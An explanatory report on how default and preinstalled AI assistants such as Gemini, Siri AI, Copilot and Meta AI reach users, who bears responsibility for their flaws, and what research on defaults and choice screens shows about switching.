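# Default AI assistants: how preinstallation decides which models people use, and who answers for their flaws

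## Default assistants and the companies behind them

A default AI assistant is the one that a phone, computer, search engine or messaging app opens unless the user has chosen another. "AI assistant" here means a product that uses an AI model to answer requests or carry out tasks. Google's Gemini, Apple's Siri AI, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI all come with products that people already own or use. These companies control phones, operating systems and apps with billions of users, so their choice of what a button opens can determine which model many people use first. Competition authorities have dealt with such choices for decades, first in browsers and then in search engines. AI models add another difficulty, because a model can be wrong or unsafe in the same way for everyone who uses it.

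### From the button to the model

Gemini comes on every Samsung Galaxy S25 and opens with a long press of the power button, as Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) recorded in *Imposing AI*. A new owner who holds the button and asks for something is therefore using Gemini by default.

Samsung made the phone and the software that gives the button its function, and Google has paid Samsung to install Gemini on the phone. The phone runs Android, Google's operating system, which stores a setting for the phone's assistant and opens the app selected in that setting. The Gemini app, also made by Google, sends what the owner says or types over the internet to Google's data centres. A Gemini model there generates a response, and the app shows it on the screen or reads it aloud.

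The Gemini model that does this work depends on what the owner pays. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that free accounts have had only Flash-Lite since 9 October 2026, while Google keeps stronger models such as Gemini 4 Argon for paying subscribers. People who have never thought about assistants, and therefore don't pay for one, get the lightest model in the range, so test results for Google's best model tell them little about the assistant they use.

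An assistant can also respond by taking an action. Google's *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* describes a traveller who photographs a tour brochure and asks Gemini to find a similar tour for six people on Expedia. Gemini works on the request in the background, and the traveller gives the final confirmation. The chain of companies behind the response then includes Expedia and the tour operator.

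In this chain, Google is the *model developer*, the company that trains the AI model, and Samsung is a *distributor*, a company that puts an assistant in front of users. Operating-system owners, mobile carriers and app owners can also be distributors. One company may fill both roles, as Google does on its own Pixel phones. *Distribution power* is the ability to decide which assistant many people encounter first. Samsung and Google share this power on a Galaxy phone, where Samsung decides which assistant the button opens and Google decides which one opens when someone says "Hey Google".

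### Default, preinstalled, bundled, tied

People use these four words loosely, and device owners find the differences hard to see because in every case the assistant is already there.

A *default* is the option that applies unless the user changes it. In iOS 27, the iPhone software that Apple announced in June 2026, the Siri app starts with Siri AI. Users who know the menu exists can quickly switch to ChatGPT by holding a finger on the text field, tapping "Ask…" and picking it from a pop-up, as Mendes (2026) explains in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*.

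*Preinstallation* means putting software on a device before it goes on sale. Preinstalled software is not necessarily the default. The Galaxy S25 comes with both Gemini and Samsung's older assistant, Bixby, but the power button opens Gemini.

*Bundling* means supplying two products together, whether or not customers can also get each one separately. Microsoft added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 subscriptions for households in January 2025. At the same time, it raised the price of the personal plan by 43 per cent and the family plan by 30 per cent, according to Beignon and colleagues.

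*Tying* is stricter because a company supplies one product only if the customer also takes another. For years Google licensed its Play app store to phone makers only if they also installed Google Search and the Chrome browser. The customer in this case was the phone maker, and the person who bought the phone never saw the condition.

### AI that arrives without a rival

All four terms suit cases where assistants compete with each other. Much AI reaches people in a weaker way, inside a product they use for something else, where the only other option offered is not to use AI.

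To document this, Beignon and colleagues, three researchers in human–computer interaction, spent four months from September 2024 collecting screenshots of AI features that companies had added to software that previously worked without generative AI. They also asked colleagues, friends and followers on the social network Mastodon for examples. They sorted the resulting 90 examples, from 53 interfaces, by tactic and compared the tactics with an existing catalogue of deceptive design patterns, which are interface choices that steer people in ways that serve the company.

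Snapchat pinned its assistant above users' chats with friends, and users could not remove it. Strava, an app for recording runs and rides, added AI comments to users' activities with no way to turn them off. The search engine Qwant placed a huge box of AI text above its web results, so users had to scroll further to reach the links. In the note-taking program Notion, pressing the space bar opened the assistant, whereas other keyboard commands required a slash, and people opened it by accident. When an app did let users decline, the button often read "maybe later".

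The researchers concede that "deceptive" is an awkward word for this. People know they are using AI, and nobody has tricked them into a purchase; the complaint is that they had no say. The collection is good evidence that large companies use such tactics, but it doesn't show how common or effective the tactics are. The researchers publish no counts because the sample is not representative, and they did not measure whether any of the tactics made people use AI more. They also care mainly about the environmental cost of AI, and their examples lean towards the apps they use themselves.

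They observe that a company that hosts its own service can change the interface overnight for every user at once. This matters well beyond the environmental argument, because it means a company can set a default after the purchase.

### Where the assistants sit in 2026

Android phones had carried Google Assistant since 2016. In early August 2026, Google emailed users that it would discontinue Assistant on mobile devices. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Assistant Shutting Down On Mobile Devices On September 4* (2026) reproduced the message. Gemini was to replace Assistant on phones, watches, compatible headphones and Android Auto, Google's system for cars. Google had first planned the change for 2025. *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android* (Li, 2026) reported that the removal appeared to be reaching phones widely by 28 September 2026.

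According to Google's *Introducing Gemini, your new personal AI assistant*, Gemini is available in more than 200 countries on phones and tablets with at least two gigabytes of memory and Android 9 or later, except those running the slimmed-down Android Go. Android 9 dates from 2018, so many owners had bought a phone with a different assistant years before Gemini existed, and Google later replaced that assistant. "Hey Google" still works but now opens Gemini. Google also carries over some preferences and history. In most countries, for example, it checks a person's recent calls and messages from Google Assistant to work out whom they want to reach. Google acknowledges that simple requests may sometimes take longer than before.

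Google Search changed in a similar way. AI Overviews are generated answers that appear above the links, and AI Mode is a conversational form of search. In July 2026 Google's chief executive told investors that the company had combined the two into one search experience (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). By November Haynes described AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional search as becoming a single product (Haynes, 2026, *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*).

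| Placement | Distributor | Model developer | How people meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Android | Google | Google | Replaced Google Assistant from September 2026 |
| Gemini on Galaxy S25 | Samsung | Google | Long press of the power button |
| Siri AI on iPhone | Apple | Apple, working from Google's Gemini | Default in the Siri app of iOS 27, announced June 2026 |
| Copilot in Windows and Microsoft 365 | Microsoft | OpenAI at first | Part of the operating system; in household subscriptions since January 2025 |
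| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Meta | Meta | A chat entry, and the search bar once meant for finding contacts |
| AI answers in Google Search | Google | Google | Above or among the ordinary results |

The WhatsApp entry comes from the collection by Beignon and colleagues. They noticed that the search bar people had used to find friends and old conversations now also led to Meta's assistant.

### The agreement between Apple and Google

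Siri AI is the hardest of these default assistants to describe because one company owns the brand and another owns much of the technology.

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement (Google, 2026). Apple would build the next generation of its own models, the Apple Foundation Models, on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology, and those models would help power a more personalised Siri later that year. The statement said that Apple had concluded after an evaluation that Google offered the most capable foundation. Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features, would continue to run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, the server system that Apple designed so that nobody can read users' requests.

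The statement gives no price and no division of responsibilities. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* collects press reports about the other terms, most of them unconfirmed. Bloomberg put the price at $1 billion a year, paid by Apple. In web search, by contrast, Google pays Apple to be the default. The *Financial Times* reported that the companies had written the deal as a cloud-computing contract rather than a licence. According to *The Information*, Apple would fine-tune Google's models (train them further for its own purposes) and control the interface. The first model supplied was reportedly a Gemini model that the companies had modified for Apple's servers, with 1.2 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

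Apple (2026) gave more detail in June 2026, when it announced Siri AI. A request goes either to a model on the device or to a larger one in Private Cloud Compute. Apple promises that user data there is not stored and that no one, including Apple, can access it. In an explanation that 9to5Mac reproduced, Apple said its cloud models came out of its collaboration with Google and that outside researchers can check the privacy design. Apple kept its January promise that Apple Intelligence would stay on Private Cloud Compute, but that system now includes Google's machines in Google's data centres. *Apple Intelligence in appleOS 27* (2026) quotes a description of a tamper-evident register of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system, and the software developer Simon Willison noted that the models run there on Nvidia chips.

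Sources differ on whether Siri AI is simply Gemini under another name. Willison refers to the cloud models as Gemini models. iDrop News' *Siri Isn’t Gemini* calls them cousins, and quotes Apple's research site on a family of five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". If Apple only adjusted a finished Gemini model, a fault in Gemini could well appear in Siri too, but if the two companies trained new models to Apple's specification, the faults may be Apple's own. The public descriptions support something in between, and they do not show how much of Gemini's behaviour the models kept.

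The word "default" also fits this arrangement poorly, because a default is something a user can change. iPhone owners can switch from Siri to ChatGPT, but in January it was unclear whether they would be able to keep Siri and change the model beneath it, as Madhavi Singh of Yale Law School pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *Google–Apple Gemini Deal Underscores Tech’s Antitrust Catch-22* (2026). Early reports had described the deal as non-exclusive, which lets Apple add other suppliers but doesn't in itself give users a choice of model. Singh thinks a model is closer to infrastructure, such as a search engine or an app store, than to a component, because it shapes what information people come across. This is her reply to the defence that Apple also chooses the supplier of its camera lenses and nobody expects a say in that. The comparison with lenses does seem weak for a system that answers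 medical questions or sends messages in its owner's name. But Singh also grants that Siri was not yet a main route to AI, since most people still opened a separate app or a browser.

### Reach and use

Distributors like to publish large numbers, which measure different things. *Reach* is the number of people who have access to an assistant or are shown it. *Use* is what people choose to do with it.

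The research firm Omdia estimates that about 5 billion Android phones and iPhones are active worldwide, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026). This is an upper limit on the number of phones Google and Apple could reach with their assistants, since it includes phones too old for the new assistants and some 427 million phones in the EU, where Apple has withheld Siri AI from iPhones.

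AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026, according to *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026). Google calls these people active users, but a person becomes one by searching the web as usual and finding an AI answer at the top of the page, so the figure is much closer to a measure of reach than of use. Using AI Mode, which had passed 1 billion monthly users by then, used to involve more of a choice. Now that Google has merged the two, the number of people who use AI in its search engine will approach the number who use the search engine at all, and will become a weaker indication of what people wanted.

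More figures are available for the Gemini app. It had 400 million monthly users in May 2025, 650 million in the third quarter of that year, 950 million in July 2026 and more than 1 billion by late October. These totals combine people who sought out Gemini, including iPhone owners who downloaded it, with people whose phones Google switched over. The app gained about 100 million users a quarter from the autumn of 2025 to July 2026, then about 50 million in the quarter when Google began to remove Assistant. These figures show no jump from the forced switch, though "more than 1 billion" is rounded and the removal had begun only weeks earlier.

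A monthly user may have opened the app only once. Rijo points out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave no figure for daily use in October. In July Pichai had said that daily users tripled in a year, but he didn't give the starting number. The best evidence of real use comes from the year to May 2026, when daily requests grew more than sevenfold while monthly users a little more than doubled, so the average user was making about three times as many requests as before. Yet by one count ChatGPT, which has no phone platform of its own, still drew half of all US prompts in June 2026.

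According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Google's Sundar Pichai credited AI with the fastest yearly growth in search queries in five years. People may be searching more because they like the answers or because the first answer did not help, and a count of queries cannot distinguish the two.

### Who can lose by a flaw

Reach matters for safety because the more people use a model, the more people its flaws can affect. A *model flaw* is a repeatable fault in a model's behaviour, such as false answers, unsafe advice or a tendency to follow instructions hidden in a web page. A *correlated failure* occurs when the same fault affects many people at once because they all depend on the same model.

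Suppose the model behind the tour booking tends to misread dates, and the user confirms without looking closely and pays for the wrong week. The five companions also lose their holiday, although they are bystanders who never touched the phone or accepted any terms of service. Samsung, the distributor, may face complaints and returned phones over a model it did not train and cannot repair. Google, the model developer, has to find the fault and may have to pay for it. An insurer may cover part of the loss, for the travellers or for one of the companies, unless the policy excludes harm by AI. The public bears whatever nobody else covers, which is little more than some court time for a lost holiday but could include hospital treatment after bad medical advice.

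Responsibility would be less clear in the same situation on an iPhone. Apple would be the distributor and at least partly the developer, while Google would supply the underlying technology and own some of the servers. Since neither company keeps the request, the best evidence of what went wrong might be the conversation history in the user's Siri app.

Users already have to do some of the checking themselves. Google warns people who move to Gemini that it "might not always get it right" and suggests checking its sources, using its double-check feature, or turning to Google Search for critical facts. Google Search, though, now puts Google's own AI answer at the top of the page.

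## Why people keep the option set for them

Some people are much more likely than others to keep a default. About 90 per cent of iPhone users browse with Safari, the iPhone's default browser. Samsung makes its own browser the default on its phones, but only about a quarter of Samsung users stay with it. Akesson, Luca and colleagues cite both figures from the UK's competition regulator in *Can browser choice screens be effective?* Samsung phones also come with Google's Chrome, so buyers who already like Chrome don't have to download it.

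People may stay with a default because they like it. Four mechanisms can keep them from switching even when they would be happier with something else. Much of the research on defaults is about choices such as retirement saving and organ donation. A smaller, newer set of studies covers search engines and browsers, which are closer to AI assistants.

### Four reasons for staying

The most obvious reason is *switching cost*, the time and trouble of making a change. The UK regulator counted about six steps to change the default browser on an iPhone and about seven on an Android phone. Changing the default search engine can take more than 10 to 15 steps on one device, according to the *Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026) that DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google, filed with a US appeals court. Researchers can test for switching cost by guiding people through the settings. If many then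 leave the default, effort was probably what had kept them there.

*Inattention* means not reconsidering a default even when one would prefer another option. According to DuckDuckGo, many people do not know that their device has a default search engine or that they can change it. Simplifying the settings menu does not help people who never think to open it. To detect inattention, researchers can move people to an option they like less, show them how to switch back, and wait. People who stay because switching takes effort should decide early whether it is worth it, whereas inattentive people switch back gradually over weeks, as each of them thinks of it.

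People may also read a default as a recommendation. A buyer can reasonably suppose that a phone maker knows more about assistants than most customers and has picked a good one. That assumption is less safe when the supplier has paid for the position, as Google did with Samsung. Researchers can test whether people read defaults this way by varying who sets them. If people accept a default from an organisation they trust but reject the same default from one they distrust, they are treating it as advice. Effort and forgetfulness would lead them to keep it equally often in both cases.

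Finally, people may never learn what the alternative is like. Economists call something an *experience good* if people have to use it to judge its quality. Someone who has always used one search engine can only guess how good another is, and may guess too low. This person may already be paying attention and find it easy to switch, but still prefer the default, so neither a reminder nor an easier menu will change their choice. Researchers can identify such people by having users try the alternative for a while and then letting them choose again.

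### How strong defaults are on average

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results on defaults, covering 73,675 people and decisions ranging from medical care to shopping. Each study compared people who had to opt in to something with people who got it unless they opted out.

On average, preselecting an option moved choices toward it by 0.68 standard deviations (Cohen's d, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83). The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another. In the 38 results on yes-or-no choices, preselection raised the share of people who ended up with the option by an average of 27 percentage points. With an increase of that size, if 40 people in 100 would have opted in, about 67 would have stayed in when they had to opt out.

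The effect is large for such a small change, but it varies widely. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect, and in two, preselecting an option made people less likely to have it. Jachimowicz and colleagues calculated that about 98 per cent of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor predictor of how strong any particular default will be, including the default on a phone.

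Defaults worked better for consumer purchases than for other decisions, and worse for environmental ones. They also tended to work better when they looked like a recommendation, or when people saw the preset option as the status quo and felt they would be giving something up by leaving it. How easily people could switch made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence that the effort of switching doesn't matter, because two raters had judged these features from each study's design and few of the studies varied the effort much. Governments sometimes vary it a great deal. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

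In *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, an article in Behavioral Scientist, the same researchers suggest that the variation arises because people with strong opinions will take the trouble to override a default, while people who care little will not. They give search engines as an example of something people care little about.

The meta-analysis can't show what would happen if a phone had no default, because it excluded comparisons between a default and a forced choice. The 27 points are the difference between people's choices under two opposite defaults. Asking people to choose could have a much smaller effect, particularly if most of them would pick what they already have.

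### Paying people to use Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran a field experiment to separate the effects of inattention, lack of experience and the effort of switching. In March and April 2024 they used Prolific, a paid survey website, to recruit US adults who used desktop or laptop computers. Of the 2,354 people who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, the analysis covers the 1,461 who kept it for two months, searched often enough and had one consistent search engine at the start. About 96 per cent of these 1,461 people used Google, and the researchers randomly divided those users into four groups.

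| Group | What the researchers asked Google users to do | People analysed | Later share of searches on Bing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Read how to change their bookmarks | 52 | 1% |
| Active Choice | Name the search engine they wanted and follow instructions to set it | 149 | 2.5% |
| Default Change | Use Bing for two days for $10, with no instructions afterwards | 136 | 40% |
| Switch Bonus | Use Bing for 14 days for $1, $10 or $25, then make an active choice | 1,059 | 22% |

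In the Active Choice group, where the researchers asked people to choose a search engine, only 1.2 per cent of Google users moved to Bing. That is about two people out of 149, so the exact figure means little, but clearly very few Google users wanted to switch and just needed to be shown how. Among the Bing users, of whom there were only 32, 14 per cent moved to Google. Most of them used Edge, the Microsoft browser that has Bing as its default, and some had apparently stayed with Bing without preferring it.

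In the Switch Bonus group, paying people $1 to use Bing for two weeks brought its share of searches to 31 per cent. A payment of $10 brought it to 64 per cent, and $25 to 74 per cent. Many people were close to indifferent between the two search engines, as Jachimowicz and colleagues had supposed, but a substantial minority would not give up Google even for $25.

After the two weeks, the researchers asked everyone in the Switch Bonus group to choose a search engine again, this time without payment. Of those who had switched to Bing, 33 per cent kept it. People who accept money to try Bing may dislike it less than average, so a fairer comparison includes those who refused. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22 per cent of searches in the Switch Bonus group and 2.5 per cent in the Active Choice group. The Switch Bonus figure excludes people whose Bing pages the researchers had altered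 for a separate test. Both groups had made an active choice, but only the Switch Bonus group was offered payment to use Bing for two weeks.

People's opinions also moved toward Bing. Before the trial, those who took the $10 offer rated Google well above Bing, and two weeks of using Bing closed about a third of the gap. When the researchers later asked why they had stayed with Bing, 66 per cent said it was better than they had expected and 57 per cent said they had got used to it (they could give more than one reason). People can get used to a search engine without discovering that it is good. If habit explains much of the change, people would come to like almost any tolerable search engine they were given, and their later satisfaction would be poor evidence that the default had been a good one. Allcott and colleagues found that their predictions of market share were almost the same under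 either explanation.

The Default Change group most closely resembles users whose default has been changed by a company. The researchers offered people $10 to use Bing for two days, and 81 per cent accepted. The researchers did not ask them to choose again afterwards. Among those who accepted, Bing's share fell from 100 per cent to 66 per cent after a week, 60 per cent after two weeks and 46 per cent after two months. This slow return to Google is what we would expect if users were inattentive. In the exit survey, 42 per cent of those still on Bing said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, while 38 per cent said they wanted to stay.

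The Default Change group was paid to use Bing for only two days, compared with two weeks for the Switch Bonus group, yet it ended up using Bing nearly twice as much. This is most likely because the researchers prompted the Switch Bonus group to reconsider. Many people in the Default Change group would probably have returned to Google if prompted too.

In the separate test, the researchers made Bing worse for some people in the Switch Bonus group by reversing the order of the ordinary results on each page. These people rated Bing lower than others did and clicked the top result less often. The effect on whether they kept Bing was small and uncertain. Bing's share was 3.4 percentage points lower, and the data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of 9 points. People can evidently notice that a product has got worse without leaving it in large numbers.

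The experiment did not vary who had set the default, so it cannot show how many people treat a default as a recommendation. Some people may have had low expectations of Bing because they saw that Google was the default on so many devices and took this as a sign that it was better.

### A rule for when people switch

Allcott and colleagues put these mechanisms into a simple model. A user switches only if two conditions hold: the user is paying attention, and the gain in quality that the user expects from the alternative exceeds the cost of switching. Expected quality includes personal taste, and it can be wrong. The share of people who use the alternative to a default is then

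share using the alternative = (1 − φ) × S

where φ is the share of people who never pay attention and S is the share who would switch if they did. Mistaken beliefs and switching costs both make S smaller.

Suppose 34 per cent of people are inattentive and so keep the default, switching takes no money or effort, and 30 per cent of people would prefer a rival assistant if they knew what it was like. The rival then gets 0.66 × 0.30, or 19.8 per cent of users. If most people wrongly think the rival is poor, so that only 5 per cent would choose it, its share drops to 0.66 × 0.05, or 3.3 per cent.

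When people hold those mistaken beliefs, a screen that makes everyone choose raises the rival's share from 3.3 to 5 per cent. Correcting the beliefs without prompting anyone to choose raises it to 19.8 per cent, and doing both raises it to 30 per cent. The combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains because some people need both a reason to switch and a reminder.

The 34 per cent in the example is the researchers' estimate of φ, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 20 to 41 per cent. They call these people permanently inattentive, although two months is too short to establish that someone would never reconsider. Everyone else had an estimated 82 per cent chance of thinking about the choice in any two-week period. The estimated switching cost was less than half a cent per two weeks. The median Chrome user would have wanted $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after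 trying it. That 21-cent drop was enough to change the choice of a good number of people because so many were nearly indifferent.

Allcott and colleagues rejected the idea that their results could be explained by people ignoring choices when little depends on them, which may be sensible. If people ignored only unimportant choices, those who strongly preferred Google would have switched back soon after the researchers moved them to Bing, but too many stayed with Bing for that explanation to fit.

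The estimate of a tiny switching cost warrants more caution than the estimate of inattention. The researchers inferred the switching cost mainly from the small difference between the Active Choice and Control groups, and few people in either group wanted to leave Google. They also studied only computers, and they say switching may be harder on phones.

In *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, Hovenkamp (2024) argues that a small switching cost can have large effects in the long run. In his theoretical model, a search engine improves as more people use it, so when a default draws users away from rivals, the rivals' results get worse and more users leave. The shift in demand equals σ / [2(t − η)], where σ is the switching cost, t is the strength of people's personal tastes, and η is how much a search engine gains from additional users. If t is 1, raising η from 0 to 0.9 makes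 the shift ten times as large, from half of σ to five times σ.

Whether this happens depends on the real size of η, and the best available estimate is low. Allcott and colleagues estimate from Bing's records that access to all of Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches in which people click the top result from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. They describe this part of their work as more speculative than the experiment.

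### What users would gain or lose

A *choice screen* makes users pick among several providers instead of keeping a preset one. The researchers used their model to predict how choice screens and other policies would change US desktop search. They also estimated the benefit to users as the amount of money that would leave them equally well off.

| Policy | Google's share | Average gain or loss per user per year |
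|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | – |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | $0.07 gain |
| Bing as default in every browser | 50.1% | $72.93 loss |
| Bing as default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | $0.06 gain |

The choice screen does little because most Chrome users would pick Google. Making Bing the default takes a lot of business from Google, but largely because inattentive people stay with a search engine they don't want. In the illustrative example above, the rival would get 53.8 per cent of users if it were the default, although only 30 per cent prefer it.

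A delayed choice screen is meant to avoid this. People use Bing for two weeks, long enough to find out what it is like, and the screen then prompts everyone to choose, including those who would otherwise have forgotten. Google would lose about 15 percentage points of market share, and users would be no worse off on average. Nobody has tried this policy in a real market, and the researchers acknowledge it would be difficult to carry out. Its effect on users also depends on how often they have to repeat the two weeks, which the calculation assumes is once every six years, when people replace their computers.

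The loss of $72.93 is also uncertain because the experiment offered nobody more than $25, so we can't tell how much the most loyal Google users would have demanded. The researchers valued each of these users' preference for Google at $25 for two weeks. With a ceiling of $50, the loss would be about $110 a year.

A choice screen can benefit users without weakening the largest company. In a further calculation, if every browser, including Edge, made people choose, users would gain $5.47 a year on average, but Google's share would rise slightly, to 89.1 per cent. Nearly all the gain would go to Edge users who prefer Google and had never got round to changing.

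These results apply most directly to people like the participants, who were younger, better educated and better paid than US adults in general. People who take surveys for money may also respond more readily to a $10 offer. Few were using computers managed by an employer, where defaults may be harder to change. The study covers only Google and Bing. Three of its five authors used to work at Microsoft Research, and another has been a litigation consultant for Google. Microsoft supplied the Bing data.

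### Why choice screens work in some studies and not in others

The EU has required choice screens, a US court has declined to order them for Google, and some research supports each position. KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, told the UK regulator that choice screens alone had failed to change European markets. It cited an analysis that found the EU's screens had reduced the market shares of Google Search and Chrome by less than 2 per cent. Yet Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, found that an EU choice screen more than doubled the use of Firefox on iPhones.

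The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for very large platforms, has required browser choice screens on iPhones and Android phones since March 2024. One study used data from Mozilla, which makes Firefox, to compare daily use in the 27 EU countries with use in 43 other countries from 2022 to 2025. It estimated the law's effect from the difference after March 2024. From the fifteenth month onwards, Firefox use in the EU was an estimated 113 per cent higher on Apple's devices than it would have been without the law, and 12 per cent higher on Android.

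These findings differ less than they seem to, because one measures a small browser's gain and the other a large company's loss. If 1 person in 100 uses a small browser and its use grows by 113 per cent, it still has only about 2 in 100, and its competitors together have lost little more than 1 per cent of their users. Firefox averaged about 870,000 daily users on Apple's devices across the EU over the period. In the US experiment, Bing's share nearly tripled in the Active Choice group, from 0.7 to 1.9 per cent, even though that group seemed hardly to respond.

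The difference between Apple and Android has more to do with how many people saw the screen. Apple showed it to existing users when they opened Safari after a software update, and later showed it again to those who still had Safari as their default. On Android it appeared mainly on new or reset phones that had Chrome as the default. Akesson and colleagues estimate very roughly that Firefox use rose by 33 to 68 per cent among the Android users who saw a screen.

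Apple also changed its design, which at first let people tap "Not Now" and keep Safari. From iOS 18.2, they had to scroll through the whole list and pick a browser, and a newly downloaded choice replaced Safari in the row of icons at the bottom of the home screen. On most Android phones, Chrome kept its place there whatever the user chose. Because several things differed at once, the study cannot show how much each contributed.

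In the EU data, Firefox use on Apple's devices was only about 12 per cent higher in the first month, but it kept growing. That growth counts against a common criticism, made by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), that earlier choice screens had modest and short-lived effects. But the data cover a single browser, so they don't show which browsers lost users or whether people were happier. Two of the study's seven authors work for Mozilla, which benefits when people choose Firefox.

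*Can browser choice screens be effective?* reports an earlier experiment, commissioned by Mozilla, that tested choice-screen designs on 12,000 people in Germany, Spain and Poland. Participants set up a realistic simulated Samsung phone or Windows computer. A control group received the usual default, Samsung Internet or Microsoft Edge. Three groups saw a choice screen during set-up, with either 12 browsers and little information, 12 browsers with descriptions and ratings, or five browsers with descriptions and ratings. Another group saw the five-browser screen only after clicking on the preset browser.

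Timing made the largest difference. In each group that chose a browser during set-up, 11 per cent of people picked the preset one, compared with 19 per cent in the group that chose just after clicking on it. Chrome's share was 54 per cent in that group and about 60 per cent in the others. Adding information reduced the share who picked a browser from Google, Samsung or Microsoft only from 73 to 70 per cent.

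Order mattered too, though less for a firm favourite. On the phone, Samsung Internet got 15 per cent of choices when it was listed first and half as many when it was fourth. Across both devices, Chrome lost only about a ninth of its support when it moved from first to fourth. Drawing on this kind of evidence, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority wants search engines listed in random order because a place at the top can strongly affect what people pick, as it explains in its *Proposed User Choice CR roundtable summary*. DuckDuckGo, by contrast, found no significant effect when it put Google on the last page of a search-engine menu, according to Axios' *Google rival's study urges letting mobile users pick search defaults* (2020). Google is so well known that people may look for it wherever it is, much as they did with Chrome.

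In the EU, Apple shows its choice screen when people open Safari, the moment that most favoured the preset browser in the imitation set-up. Firefox still gained far more on Apple's devices than on Android, where the screen appears during device set-up. This suggests that how many people see a choice screen can matter more than when they see it.

In the imitation set-up, 51 per cent of the control group expected to leave their default within six months, while over 98 per cent of those who had chosen a browser expected to keep it. People can easily state such expectations without acting on them. Of the control-group members who expected to leave, 29 per cent were uncomfortable about changing the setting. Given what Allcott and colleagues saw among people who had forgotten to go back to Google, many of the others might not have got round to it either.

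Tests without real consequences can also exaggerate what a choice screen will do. DuckDuckGo's test, with another 12,000 people, predicted that a choice screen would cut Google's share of mobile search by 20 per cent in the United States, 22 per cent in Britain and 16 per cent in Australia. The economists Decarolis, Li and Paternollo later measured the effect of the real choice screens that Google introduced in Europe, Russia and Turkey. As Hovenkamp summarises their results, Google's share fell by between less than 2 per cent and 12 per cent, depending on the country and the screen. Part of that range may reflect how good and how well known the local competitors were.

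Choice screens also take time. ICLE objects in particular to showing them repeatedly to people who have already decided. In Mozilla's experiment, a single screen did not noticeably lengthen set-up, and people who saw one felt more in control, but the experiment did not include repeated prompts.

The largest gap in this research is search engines on phones, where Allcott and colleagues could not run their experiment. *Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes an experiment that would help to fill this gap, with 15 groups, nine of them on iPhones. Small automated programs on the iPhone change the default search engine, and participants export their browsing history to show the researchers what they used. Some people choose from a list of five search engines, others from a list with Google at the end or missing, and one group gets DuckDuckGo without a choice. Another group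 has to change search engines and keep the new one for at least a week, which would show whether experience changes people's minds on phones as it did on computers. As of the paper's description in September 2025, the researchers were still collecting data and gave no results.

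## Whether preinstallation wins users for AI assistants

Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows, but only 4 per cent of Americans who use AI assistants rely mainly on it. Google's Gemini, which comes with Android phones, is the main assistant of 25 per cent. ChatGPT has no operating system behind it and is the main assistant of 58 per cent. These figures come from Zou's June 2026 survey of 1,999 people, reported in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026). They are evidence against the strong claim that whoever controls the device decides which model people use. They fit better with a weaker claim, that preinstallation gets people to try an assistant. Surveys can't fully settle either claim, because they record what people use without changing anyone's default.

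### What the usage figures measure

Zou, who works at the company Profound, used the website Prolific to recruit people who had used an assistant in the past month. Prolific also supplied participants for the Bing experiment. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, which included people who never use AI. The first column of figures below comes from Pew's chart of the results, *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*, and the other columns come from Zou.

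| Assistant | Ever use it (all US adults) | Used it in the past month (assistant users) | Main assistant (assistant users) | Pay for it themselves (users of that assistant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 86% | 58% | 25% |
| Gemini | 24% | 77% | 25% | 12% |
| Copilot | 17% | 35% | 4% | 8% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 21% | under 1% | not reported |
| Claude | 6% | 34% | 7% | 23% |

An effect of preinstallation is most likely to show up in whether people ever use an assistant, since even occasional use counts. About half of US adults use chatbots, so Pew's figures imply that roughly half of chatbot users use Gemini and a third use Copilot. Zou reports a similar share for Copilot but much higher shares for Gemini and Claude, probably because people who take online surveys try more assistants than most. Pew may also miss some use of default assistants, because someone who holds the power button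 to ask about the weather may not think of this as using a chatbot.

Having an assistant on the phone is not enough to make people use it. Half of adults never use chatbots, and six in ten of them told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, while fewer than a third said the same of not knowing how. Defaults seem to increase use most when people don't have to open anything. Six in ten of all adults read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, which is more than use chatbots.

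The share of users who make an assistant their main one is a better measure of preference. About 68 per cent of people who had used ChatGPT in the past month made it their main assistant, compared with 33 per cent for Gemini, 12 per cent for Copilot and 3 per cent for Meta AI. Copilot and Claude had almost the same number of users, but Claude, which people usually have to seek out, was 1.7 times as likely to be someone's main assistant.

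This measure is somewhat biased against default assistants, though. Zou asked about using assistants for information, work or study, coding, creative work, personal advice and companionship, with no separate category for calls, alarms or directions. The measure also defines a person's main assistant as the one they use for most kinds of task, regardless of how often they do each.

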